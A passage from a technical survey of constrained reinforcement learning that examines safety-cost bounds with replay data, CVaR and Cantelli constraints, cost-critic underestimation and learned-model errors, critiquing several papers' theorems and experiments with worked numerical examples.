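A real buffer contains data from many past policies. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, handle this by deriving one bound for each past policy and averaging the bounds, which is valid because an average of valid bounds is itself valid. They state the result for rewards. For costs, the error term becomes

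2γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × the average of TV(s) between π' and the policy that collected the data,

where the average runs over the stored states of all the past policies. This bound has the same ε_C and the same averaging over states as the bound of Achiam and colleagues, and it reduces to theirs when all the data come from π. Replacing the average distance by the maximum, and ε_C by 2 D(π, π') × max|A_C|, turns it into the product bound. It is therefore never weaker than the product bound. In the example its error term is 2.13 instead of 4.01, and the upper bound of 3.75 is no longer vacuous. If half of the data came from π itself, the error term would be 1.75, compared with 1.36 for entirely fresh data.

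In *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022), the penalty for reusing data depends on the candidate policy's distance from the earlier policies as well as from the current one. The triangle inequality limits these distances. If each update moves the policy by a TV distance of at most η in every state, the candidate is at most η from the current policy, 2η from the previous one, and so on. If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from the current policy and the three before it, the average distance is at most 2.5η. Reuse can make this factor of the error term 2.5 times as large, but it also provides four times as much data.

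Queeney and colleagues' algorithm, GePPO, applies this limit indirectly, using the clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization. Clipping stops rewarding a change once the ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s) leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If every ratio stayed in that range, the average TV distance would be at most 0.1. For stored data, GePPO centers the range on π(a|s)/μ(a|s), so that clipping still limits the move away from the current policy. A large step can overshoot the range, so GePPO also lowers its learning rate when the measured TV distance is too large.

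Researchers had combined replay data with trust regions before. *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (2017) derives an improvement bound for mixtures of fresh and stored data, but its experiments limit only the distance between the current policy and the candidate. Kangin and Pugeault (2019), in *On-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimisation with Replay Buffers*, fit a single value function to data from several policies. They show that the resulting bias in the advantages depends on how much the policies' value functions differ, but they do not bound the candidate's return in terms of a policy distance. *Transductive Off-policy Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) later gives a lower bound for Proximal Policy Optimization with stored data. All three papers consider only reward.

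### From average cost to the worst runs

Kim and Oh use the replay surrogate to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of runs. Suppose eight runs cost 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 20. The average is 5, but the CVaR at α = 0.125 is 20, because the worst eighth is the single run that cost 20. At α = 1, the CVaR equals the average.

(The paper uses α in two senses. In its general definition of CVaR, α is the share of runs outside the tail, while in the formula that the algorithm uses, α is the tail itself. Here it always means the tail.)

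Estimating a tail directly requires many runs, since most of them fall outside it. Kim and Oh instead assume that the cost return has a Gaussian distribution, whose tail depends only on its mean and standard deviation. Let J_S(π) be the mean of the squared cost return. The variance is then J_S − J_C², and

CVaR_α = J_C + k_α × √(J_S − J_C²), with k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. The experiments use α = 0.125, which gives k_α = 1.65. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.65 standard deviations 5% of the time, so this constraint also limits the 95th percentile of the cost across runs.

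Off-policy TRC (trust region CVaR) estimates the candidate's J_C with the replay surrogate. It estimates J_S with a second surrogate of the same form, whose advantages A_S measure how much an action changes the expected squared cost. This surrogate uses γ² in place of γ because squaring a discounted cost also squares its discount. Inserting both estimates into the CVaR formula gives the candidate's estimated CVaR.

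The paper's Theorem 1 bounds the error of this estimate:

CVaR_α(π') ≤ estimated CVaR + [ 4γ max|A_C|/(1−γ)² + k_α E ] × D(μ, π') × D(π, π')

The first term in the brackets comes from the mean, and E covers the standard deviation:

E = [ (4γ max|A_C|/(1−γ²))² D(μ, π') D(π, π') + 8γ max|A_C| J_C(π')/(1−γ)² + 2γ² max|A_S|/(1−γ²)² ] / estimated CVaR

E contains the candidate policy's true cost return J_C(π'), which is unknown, so an algorithm cannot evaluate this bound exactly even with perfect estimates of everything else.

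### A missing term in the variance

The theorem is sound for the mean but not for the standard deviation. When a robot incurs a cost c and a future cost F, the squared total (c + γF)² contains the cross term 2γcF. Changing the policy changes the expected future cost and therefore this term, but the proof keeps the future cost at its value under π.

In the hazard example, with data from the policy at 0.05, the surrogate for the mean square is 1.92, while the true value for the candidate is 2.75. Subtracting the square of the estimated mean, 1.616², gives an estimated variance of −0.69, so the standard deviation and the CVaR estimate are undefined.

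This problem occurs even when all the data are fresh. For example, if the probability of "fast" rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, the true standard deviation rises from 0.547 to 0.563, but the estimate falls to 0.509. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.125 therefore rises by only 0.013, about an eighth of the 0.103 rise given by the Gaussian formula with the true mean and variance.

The theorem's error term is too small to cover this underestimate. In the same example, the estimated CVaR is 0.090 too low and the printed error term is 0.080. With fresh data, the error term covers a smaller share of the underestimate as steps get smaller, because the underestimate shrinks in proportion to the step size while the error term shrinks with its square.

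Another flaw in the proof has the same effect. Dividing the difference between two variances by the sum of the standard deviations gives the difference between the standard deviations. The paper instead divides by the CVaR, which also includes the mean cost, so the error term is too small when the mean is large and the spread is small.

### A trust region that shrinks as the data age

Like CPO, off-policy TRC drops the error term and uses a trust region instead, but the size of this region depends on the age of the data. By the triangle inequality, D(μ, π') is at most D(μ, π) + D(π, π'). Applying Pinsker's inequality to each distance shows that the product D(μ, π') × D(π, π') stays small if

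y + √(xy) ≤ δ,

where x is the KL divergence between μ and π, and y is the one between π and π'. Solving for y gives the size of the permitted update:

y ≤ δ + x/2 − √( x(δ + x/4) )

With fresh data, x is zero and the limit on y is δ, which is 0.001 in the experiments. The limit falls to 0.00038 when x is also 0.001, and to 0.000084 when x is 0.01. Since the length of a step grows with the square root of the divergence, a step at x = 0.01 is about 29% as long as one with fresh data. The limit never reaches zero, and for very old data it is close to δ²/x.

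If the divergence limits held in every state, this rule would keep the worst-case error in the expected cost at or below 2γδ max|A_C|/(1−γ)², however old the data were. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, that is about 20 times the largest absolute cost advantage. But the algorithm limits only divergences averaged over the stored states, while the product bound uses maximum distances, so the bound does not cover the algorithm's update.

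The advantages must also describe the current policy, even though μ generated the data. The algorithm trains its critics on targets that give less weight to later observations when the current policy is less likely than μ to take the recorded actions. The bound assumes exact critics, but critics trained on replay data can underestimate cost.

### Simulation and robot tests

Kim and Oh updated the policy after every 1,000 new steps. In three of the six simulated tasks, each update used 5,000 steps from a buffer of 50,000. In the two locomotion tasks and the one with the Doggo robot, it used 20,000 steps from a buffer of 100,000. They tested two versions with five random seeds each. OffTRC limits the CVaR at α = 0.125. OffCPO uses α = 1, which limits the average cost and makes it a version of CPO that uses replay data.

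The simulated tasks were two locomotion problems, three navigation tasks from Safety Gym and one with a model of Jackal, a wheeled robot. Kim and Oh changed the Safety Gym tasks by giving the robot its goal position and replacing the yes-or-no hazard cost with one that rises smoothly near an obstacle. They counted each step with a cost of at least 0.5 as a violation and scored each method by its reward divided by one plus the number of violations.

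OffTRC and OffCPO had the highest scores and the fewest total violations in every task. OffTRC had fewer violations than OffCPO in the HalfCheetah, PointGoal and CarGoal tasks, and a similar number with Doggo and the two-legged Walker. Their overall scores were similar, so much of their advantage over other methods seems to come from reusing data and not from the tail constraint.

Kim and Oh tested policies trained in simulation on a real Jackal robot, without further training. The robot drove to a series of goals among obstacles, and coming closer than 0.2 meters to an obstacle counted as a failure. In ten episodes, OffTRC had no violations or failures, while CPO had a failure. The earlier TRC method, which uses only fresh data, also had no violations or failures, so the test does not show that replay data produced a safer final policy. Ten episodes without a failure are also consistent,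 at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Kim and Oh also ran the earlier TRC method on stored data, treating the data as if the current policy had collected them. This variant had more violations than off-policy TRC, which they attribute to the shift in the data. The hazard example shows how large such an error can be. Data from the policy at 0.05 have an average cost return of 0.431. If an algorithm uses this as the cost of the current policy and weights the actions by π'/π instead of π'/μ, it predicts 0.47 for the candidate, even with exact advantages, while the true value is 1.525.

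Tests with different buffer settings in PointGoal suggest that sampling error mattered more than the age of the data:

| Setting | Reward | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps per update | 17.1 | 85,211 |
| 5,000 steps per update (standard) | 14.6 | 45,238 |
| 10,000 steps per update | 14.6 | 27,951 |
| Buffer of 20,000 steps | 14.9 | 52,788 |
| Buffer of 100,000 steps | 15.1 | 45,731 |

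Using twice as many stored steps per update reduced violations by 38%, while doubling the buffer from 50,000 to 100,000 steps changed them by about 1%. Extra stored data cannot improve the J_C(π) and J_S(π) terms of the estimate, because the algorithm measures them from the newest 1,000 steps, the length of a single Safety Gym episode.

### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

The Gaussian assumption can lead to an underestimate of CVaR. The eight runs from before have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.79, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 14.5 at α = 0.125, but the true value is 20.

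Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the assumption in an extension of CPO called Canary. They limit the probability that the cost of a run exceeds b to at most α. Cantelli's inequality states that a random variable with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by at least λ with probability at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). The probability limit therefore holds for any distribution if

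J_C + √(1/α − 1) × σ ≤ b.

The left side is also the largest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. For the eight runs it is 20.3, just above the true 20. The price is a wider margin, which grows quickly as α shrinks. The table gives the number of standard deviations that must fit between the average cost and the limit:

| Tail fraction α | Probability limit, Gaussian | CVaR limit, Gaussian | Either limit, any distribution |
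|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

Canary also keeps the cross term that off-policy TRC loses. It pairs each new cost with the costs already incurred, not with those still to come:

C² = Σ_t γ^t ( γ^t c_t² + 2 y_t c_t ),

where y_t is the discounted cost accumulated before step t. Adding y_t and γ^t to the state turns the squared cost into an ordinary sum of per-step costs, so the usual surrogate and its error bound apply. For the small step from 0.10 to 0.11 in the hazard example, this surrogate gives a standard deviation of 0.559, close to the true 0.563. It still fails for large steps. For the candidate at 0.2 the estimated variance is −0.08, and the constraint then accepts the candidate for every α as long as its estimated mean is within the limit.

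The worst-case theorem covers both the mean and the variance. Let B = (1/α − 1)σ² − (b − J_C)², which is at most zero when the constraint holds. After an update with trust region δ,

J_C(π') ≤ b + K ε_C and
B(π') ≤ K × [ (1/α − 1) ε_S + 2b ε_C + (2ε_C/α) × (J_C(π) + ε_C/(1−γ)) ],

where K = √(2δ) γ/(1−γ)² is the multiplier from CPO's guarantee. Both ε_C and ε_S are maxima over the enlarged states, and ε_S is the counterpart of ε_C for the squared cost.

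The factor 1/α makes this bound even looser than CPO's. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, α = 0.02, b = 25, a current cost return of 20 and ε_C = 0.1, the bound on B is about 427,000, even without the ε_S term. But if each step costs at most 1, the cost return lies between 0 and 100, its variance is at most 2,500, and B cannot exceed 122,500. Tangri and Calliess do not discount costs in their experiments, which makes K infinite, so the theorem provides no guarantee there.

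The experimental results do not depend on that theorem. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits a learned estimate of the CVaR, and with a version of CPO that limits the measured share of runs above b. The allowed share was 2%, and each method was run with 30 seeds. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles.

| Task | Method | Runs above the limit | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
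|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the fewest runs above the limit in every task but earned less reward than the two alternatives in the table. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, which requires the average cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. It was typically 6.1 below in EcoAnt and 5.0 below in PointGoal. Most of these policies still met the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality also holds for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred.

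The same measurements are evidence against the Gaussian assumption. At 5.0 standard deviations, a Gaussian tail predicts a violation rate of around 10⁻⁷ in PointGoal, but the real rate was about 30,000 times higher. In EcoAnt, the real rate was about two million times higher than predicted. Kim and Oh also used PointGoal, though with a different cost and limit, so their formula could understate the tail there too.

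The wider margin has one statistical benefit. An estimate of the CVaR depends mainly on the runs in the tail, about 20 out of 1,000 at α = 0.02, while the mean and variance use every run with a nonzero cost. Tangri and Calliess show that if costs are common, the relative variance of Canary's constraint estimate stays bounded as α shrinks. This advantage disappears if most runs have zero cost.

### ASCPO: a limit on the worst step

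Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit a different quantity, the largest cost of any single step in an episode of H steps. They add the largest cost so far to the state and count only increases over it, so that the maximum becomes a sum. Their method, ASCPO, then requires

mean + k × variance ≤ limit.

If every policy has a variance of at least ψ, the largest step cost stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1). This follows from Cantelli's inequality and holds for any distribution, but ψ must be positive and known. If some policy can always produce the same safe result, its variance is zero, so ψ and the guaranteed probability are also zero.

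Using the variance instead of the standard deviation also widens the margin. For a 2% tail and ψ = 0.01, k must be 70. A policy with a variance of 0.04 then needs a margin of 70 × 0.04 = 2.8, while applying Cantelli's inequality directly would require only 7 × 0.2 = 1.4.

ASCPO must also predict the candidate's variance from the current policy's data. Zhao and colleagues split this variance into the average variance of runs from the same starting state and the variance between starting states, and bound each part. The first bound includes twice the largest variance of the action values in any state, multiplied by the number of steps H. This term remains even when the policy does not change. With 1,000 steps and a largest variance of 0.01, it adds 20 to the bound, although a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. As a result, even a safe policy left unchanged may appear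 to violate ASCPO's constraint, whereas it would always satisfy CPO's bound.

The printed bound also multiplies the policy distance by h(1−h), where h is the number of remaining steps. This factor is negative for h above 1, so the error term would fall as that distance grows. The intended factor is presumably h(h−1).

In the implementation, Zhao and colleagues replace one of the hardest terms in these formulas with a tuned constant, treat another factor that should equal 1 as adjustable, and use averages over states in place of some maxima. They report fewer constraint violations than existing methods in robot locomotion tasks, but the high-probability theorem does not apply to the algorithm with these changes.

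## Errors in learned cost estimates and learned models

The bounds so far assume exact cost advantages. In practice, algorithms compute them from a cost critic or from simulated runs in a learned model of the environment, and both contain errors. These errors often cause the algorithm to underestimate costs.

### A wrong critic in the cost bound

When f in the general inequality is a critic's output, ε_f is the largest absolute value over states of the expected one-step residual, c(s, a) + γf(s') − f(s), under the candidate policy. If the critic is inexact, this residual includes the critic's errors as well as the cost advantage.

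In the hazard example, γ is 0.9 and the candidate raises the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose the critic estimates the future cost from the hazard state as 1.2 instead of 1.743, and its estimate for the normal state is correct. The candidate's surrogate cost then falls from 1.583 to 1.135, below its true cost return of 1.525. The residual in the hazard state is 1 + 0.9 × 0.826 − 1.2 = 0.543, which raises the constant from 0.083 to 0.543 and the error term from 1.36 to 8.97. The resulting upper bound of 10.1 is valid but vacuous. An algorithm that drops the error term, as CPO does, would accept this candidate under a limit of 1.2.

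Smaller steps also help less when the critic is wrong. The residual of 0.543 is the same for every candidate, so the error term shrinks only in proportion to the step, not to its square. The surrogate also has the wrong slope, rising by 3.09 per unit of probability while the true cost rises by 7.58.

No batch of samples can certify ε_f. A state that makes up one in 100,000 steps has a 74% chance of being absent from a batch of 30,000 independent samples, yet its residual may be the largest. Even when a state is in the batch, the data usually contain only one next state for it, while the residual is an average over all possible next states.

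If the cost critic is too low by the same amount in every state, the prediction of CPO's surrogate doesn't change, because CPO measures J_C(π) from real trajectories and uses the critic only to compare actions. A method that takes its estimate of the total cost from the critic would underestimate that cost.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

When an optimizer selects actions for low predicted cost, the critic's random errors become systematic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the optimizer picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 6.9 while the true cost is 10. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate averages 5.0.

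Critics usually learn from targets that contain their own estimate for the next state, so the bias can accumulate. If every target used the lowest of ten estimates with fresh errors of standard deviation 0.1, each step would add a bias of −0.154. At γ = 0.99, the total bias would be −0.99 × 0.154 / 0.01, or about −15, which is more than half of a cost limit of 25. Algorithms that change the policy gradually don't fully minimize at every step, so their bias should be smaller.

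Reward estimates have the opposite bias, but it matters less for them. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward estimate can be far off and still rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be compared with an absolute limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate just below it, a method with an adaptive cost weight lowers the weight when it should raise it.

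Wu and colleagues measured the bias after adding such a weight to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that learns from replay data. They compared the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy complied poorly with the constraint. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison over 1,000 episodes for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, which sets the cost weight with a feedback controller. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost. Gao and colleagues attribute the constraint violations to this bias, but for CPO the measurement alone does not establish that, because a uniform underestimate cancels out and only errors that differ between actions distort CPO's step.

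*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still identifies cost underestimation as the reason most constrained methods that use replay data perform poorly on safety.

### A margin based on disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights. It replaces the single cost estimate with

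the mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The experiments use four critics for speed-limit tasks and six for navigation tasks, with k = 0.5 in all tasks but one. In the ten-action example, averaging six critics with independent errors raises the lowest estimate from 6.9 to 8.7. Adding half a standard deviation raises it to about 9.5, so most of the correction comes from averaging. With k = 2, the lowest estimate would be about 11.4, above the true cost of 10.

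However, the critics' errors are not independent, because all of the critics learn from the same data. If the buffer contains no run in which a particular shortcut ended in a hazard, all six critics may predict a low cost for that shortcut and barely disagree. Even if the uncertainty were Gaussian and the critics' spread measured it correctly, k = 0.5 would cover the true cost only 69% of the time.

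Wu and colleagues call their estimate an approximate upper bound but do not prove any inequality between it and the true cost. In PointButton2, a navigation task in which costs are rare, the estimate did not exceed the measured cost early in training. Their algorithm, CAL, also averages the estimate over states and actions from the replay buffer, so it does not correct for changes in which states the policy visits. CAL's constraint therefore limits an inflated estimate, and it limits the true cost only where the inflation exceeds all the errors.

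(*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) inflates more selectively: it trains the critic to keep its estimates above a threshold for unsafe actions and for actions outside the data.)

A permanent margin would cost reward, so CAL also tries to reduce the disagreement. It adds a quadratic penalty of strength κ, which changes the cost weight from ν to

max(0, ν + κ × (estimated cost − b)).

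If ν = 2, κ = 10 and the limit is 25, the effective weight is 5 at an estimated cost of 25.3 and zero at 24.7. Because the weight changes immediately instead of drifting up and down over many updates, the policy oscillates less and the buffer fills with data from the policy's neighborhood. In two example tasks, the critics' standard deviation fell toward zero during training and the inflated estimate approached the measured cost. Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough κ damps the oscillation near a local optimum, but this result does not bound the size of a violation.

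Without the margin (k = 0), CAL violated the cost limit far more often, and in PointButton2 and CarButton1 it did not reach a policy within the limit. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost but could reduce reward. CAL also makes 20 network updates per environment step in most tasks. When Wu and colleagues raised this number for the competing methods, rewards improved but compliance with the cost limit did not.

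They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where an algorithm bids on behalf of advertisers who each set a target return on investment. The data covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks, and the policy could change only once a week. In the last two weeks, CAL missed the advertisers' targets in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, while the four other methods missed them in 19.5% to 23.1%. The difference was larger in payments, the quantity to maximize, where CAL reached 209 and 226 in normalized units and the best competitor reached 59 and 96. The conservative estimate went with somewhat better compliance but fell far short of enforcing the constraint.

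### An extra cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues raise the cost itself instead of the critic's estimate. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then charges an added "intrinsic" cost for being close to them:

c_I(s) = √( Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001,

where the sum runs over the ten nearest stored states. If all ten coincide with s, the intrinsic cost is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. After normalization, MICE uses c + βc_I as the cost. It raises β when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured on sampled trajectories and lowers β when the estimate is above it.

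The paper's Theorem B.4 is the cost bound of Achiam and colleagues applied to this inflated cost. Write J_I(π) for the inflated cost return. Then

J_I(π') ≤ J_I(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_I(s, a)] + 2γ ε_I/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)],

where A_I is the expected value of c + βc_I + γV_C(s') − V_C(s) and ε_I is the largest absolute value, over states, of its average under the candidate. The theorem limits the inflated cost and, as with CPO's cost shaping, therefore also the true cost.

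The bound is looser than necessary because A_I adds the intrinsic cost to the immediate cost but still uses the value function of the original cost. As a result, A_I averages more than zero near hazards even for an unchanged policy, and the bound is no longer tight at π' = π. If the hazard example has an intrinsic cost of 1 in the hazard state and β = 0.5, the candidate's inflated cost return is 2.29 and the theorem's bound is 10.7. With the value function of the inflated cost, the bound would be 4.42.

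Theorem B.5 concerns the true cost after a MICE update:

J_C(π') ≤ b − I + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)²

Here I is the new policy's expected discounted sum of βc_I. The idea is sound, because constraining the inflated surrogate leaves a margin below b for the original surrogate. But the proof computes this margin over the states the old policy visits, while the theorem defines I over the new policy's trajectories.

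The difference can make the printed bound false. In the hazard example with β = 3.5, a limit of 4.47 and a trust region that just admits the candidate, the real margin is 2.89, but I is 5.34 because the candidate enters the hazard state more often. The printed bound is then about 1.26, below the true cost return of 1.525. Using the real margin gives a valid bound of 3.70.

Even the corrected bound assumes exact advantages, so it does not cover the underestimation that MICE was designed to remove. The margin is also small compared with the error term, which is again 1,400 ε_C at the experiments' settings. A margin equal to the whole cost limit of 25 would be too small once ε_C exceeds 0.018.

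Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks, with six seeds and 10 million steps per run. MICE violated the limit much less than the other methods while earning similar reward, and it had no violations in the speed tasks. Its estimation error approached zero during training. A simpler remedy, taking the higher of two critics' estimates, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

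Another test replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A constant adds the same cost to safe and dangerous states, so the benefit of MICE seems to depend on which states it adds cost to.

The proof that MICE's critic converges to the right values requires the extra cost to disappear. The formula for β includes a factor of γⁿ at the n-th update. With γ = 0.99, this factor falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates. An implementation that follows the formula literally therefore ends up with almost no protection against errors that persist or appear late in training.

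### The error of a learned model

An algorithm can also learn a model of the environment and predict a policy's cost by simulating the policy in that model. Let ĉ be the model's cost function, P̂ its transition probabilities and V̂(s) the cost value of policy π at state s in the model. The policy's predicted cost return Ĵ_C(π) is the average of V̂ over the starting states.

The exact formula from the proof of the cost bound applies here with f = V̂. Inside the model, V̂(s) equals the average of ĉ + γV̂(s'). Substituting this into the one-step residual gives

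J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ c − ĉ + γ ( E_P[V̂(s')] − E_P̂[V̂(s')] ) ],

where the outer average runs over the states and actions that π produces in the real environment. The first difference is the error in the immediate cost. The second is the error in the next state, measured by its effect on future cost.

Suppose the average cost error is at most ε_c and the average TV distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions is at most ε_P. If each step costs between 0 and c_max, the values of V̂ lie between 0 and c_max/(1−γ). A shift of probability ε_P can therefore change the average of V̂ by at most ε_P c_max/(1−γ), and

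| J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) | ≤ ε_c/(1−γ) + c_max γ ε_P/(1−γ)².

Transition error increases the bound far more than a cost error of the same size. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a cost error of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound, while a transition error of 0.001 adds 9.9. At γ = 0.995, the same transition error adds 39.8.

Unlike many of the policy-distance bounds, this one can be exact. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at every step of falling into a trap, where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, and a model predicts that it never falls in. The model predicts a cost return of zero, but the true value at γ = 0.99 is 9.0. The average transition error is 0.00091, slightly below 0.001 because the model correctly predicts what happens inside the trap. The resulting bound is 9.0, which equals the actual error.

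The bound is loose when the model predicts a slightly wrong state that the robot soon leaves. Suppose that in the hazard example, "slow" actually slips into the hazard state 5% of the time, but the model omits this. The candidate's true cost return is then 1.776 instead of the predicted 1.525, an error of 0.25, while the bound allows an error of up to 2.96.

The formula applies to one policy, and its errors are averages over the states that policy visits. The data available for a new candidate policy come from other policies. If the candidate spends 1% of its discounted time on states and actions where the model is completely wrong, ε_P rises from 0.001 to about 0.011 and the transition term rises to 109, which makes the bound vacuous. An optimizer that minimizes predicted cost may favor policies that visit these states and actions, for the same reason that it picks underestimated actions.

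### Constraints learned in imagination

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derive the finite-horizon version of this formula and measure its terms. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on short runs simulated by a learned model. Each run has 14 steps with costs, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is

13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P.

In their continuous-control tasks, where agents jointly move a simulated robot under a speed limit, they estimate that the average cost error is at most 0.004 per step, so it contributes about 0.05 over a 14-step run. This is tolerable because the cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to about 0.33 over the same run.

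The transition error, ε_P, is the obstacle to a useful bound. Once ε_P exceeds 0.16, the bound is vacuous, because no model can be wrong by more than 13.1 c_max over such a run. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the divergences in the training logs gives upper limits of 1.27 or more on each agent's error, which are uninformative because a TV distance never exceeds 1. A more direct estimate gives an upper limit of 0.73 per agent. The model may still be accurate, since both measures would be positive even for a perfect model, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

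Shmueli and Shperberg compared simulated and real costs in 18 runs. The model predicted too little cost in 17 of them, and in the remaining run the real cost was close to zero. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side, the shortfall was 33% of the real cost. For a two-legged robot, it averaged 35% over three runs, ranging from 4% to 68%. In the battle task, errors in the immediate cost explained less than 1% of the real cost, while errors in the next state were in the right direction to explain the shortfall. The comparison spreads each episode's cost evenly over its steps, so it checks only averages.

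CA-MAMBA deals with this bias by adjusting the cost weight according to the measured cost of the latest real episode, although the policy still learns from simulated costs. If the model underestimates all costs by the same factor, the policy update stays the same because the algorithm rescales the advantages to a standard size, and the weight still depends on the real violation.

The update rule bounds the long-run average cost even if the model is inaccurate, but it doesn't bound any individual policy's cost. Over K episodes, the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most the rise in the cost weight divided by the product of K and the step size per episode. With the paper's step size of 0.00004 per episode, a rise of 0.54 over 3,000 episodes allows an average excess of 4.5.

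The next table compares ways of setting the weight. The cost limit was zero lost soldiers in the battle and 5 or 25 for the robot. Each entry is the mean final cost over three runs.

| Cost weight | Battle, limit 0 | Robot, limit 5 | Robot, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.28 | 474 | 400 |
| Adapted to simulated cost | 2.49 | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| Adapted to measured cost | 2.05 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| Fixed at 1 (first set of runs) | 1.75 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

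Measured cost gave lower means than simulated cost in all three cases, but with only three runs each, the differences in the first two columns are within the variation between runs. The fixed weight of 1 had the lowest cost throughout. This suggests that the model ranks actions by cost well enough to guide the policy, even though its predicted totals are too low. But a fixed weight has to suit the task. At a weight of 5, the soldiers in the battle learned to avoid combat and never won.

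### A constraint that holds for a whole set of models

The real environment may also differ from the training simulator in a way that no data from the simulator can reveal. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require the constraint to hold for every transition function in a chosen set. (They keep a utility above a threshold instead of a cost below a limit, so the signs below are reversed to match the rest of the text.)

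In the hazard example, an engineer may know only that "slow" slips into the hazard state between 0% and 5% of the time. The candidate's worst-case cost return is then 1.776. Under a limit of 1.6, the candidate would pass a check in a simulator without slipping but fail the robust constraint.

Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) updates the policy in two steps. The first searches for the transition function in the set that is worst for the current policy's reward, and improves the policy within a KL trust region under that function. The second searches for the function that is worst for the constraint and moves to the closest policy whose surrogate cost under it is within the limit. (The printed formula for this step omits the factor 1/(1−γ) before the average advantage. Taken literally, it would understate the predicted change in cost by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.)

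The worst transition function depends on the policy, which complicates the bound. Sun and colleagues extend the inequality of Achiam and colleagues to worst-case returns, but the result contains the worst function for the candidate, which is unknown before the update. RCPO uses the worst one for the current policy instead, and the error bound has to pay for the substitution. If the current policy satisfies the robust constraint, Theorem 4.3 of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* limits the excess over b to

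ε + M/(1−γ) × [ 3√|A|/(1−γ)² + 2γ ε_C/(1−γ) ] × √(δ/2).

Here |A| is the number of actions, and ε is the error in finding the worst transition function. M is the largest ratio between the current policy's state distributions under two transition functions in the set, so it is at least 1. The new term, which contains the factor 1/(1−γ)³, accounts for the change in the worst transition function.

With two actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, that term alone is 300,000. Reducing it to 100, the largest possible cost return, would require δ to be about 10⁻⁹. The bound is infinite for continuous actions because |A| is infinite. The theorem still shows that a smaller trust region lowers the worst-case violation, as Proposition 2 does for CPO.

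The guarantee also depends on the search for the worst transition function. In large environments, RCPO represents this function with adjustable parameters and searches for the worst case by gradient descent. If the search stops early, it finds a function less harmful than the true worst case, so the estimated worst-case cost is too low. Sun and colleagues assume this error is at most ε and suggest a large enough neural network can satisfy the assumption, but RCPO cannot measure ε in such environments. The guarantee also does not apply if the real environment lies outside the chosen set.

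## Fixed datasets: density ratios and confidence bounds

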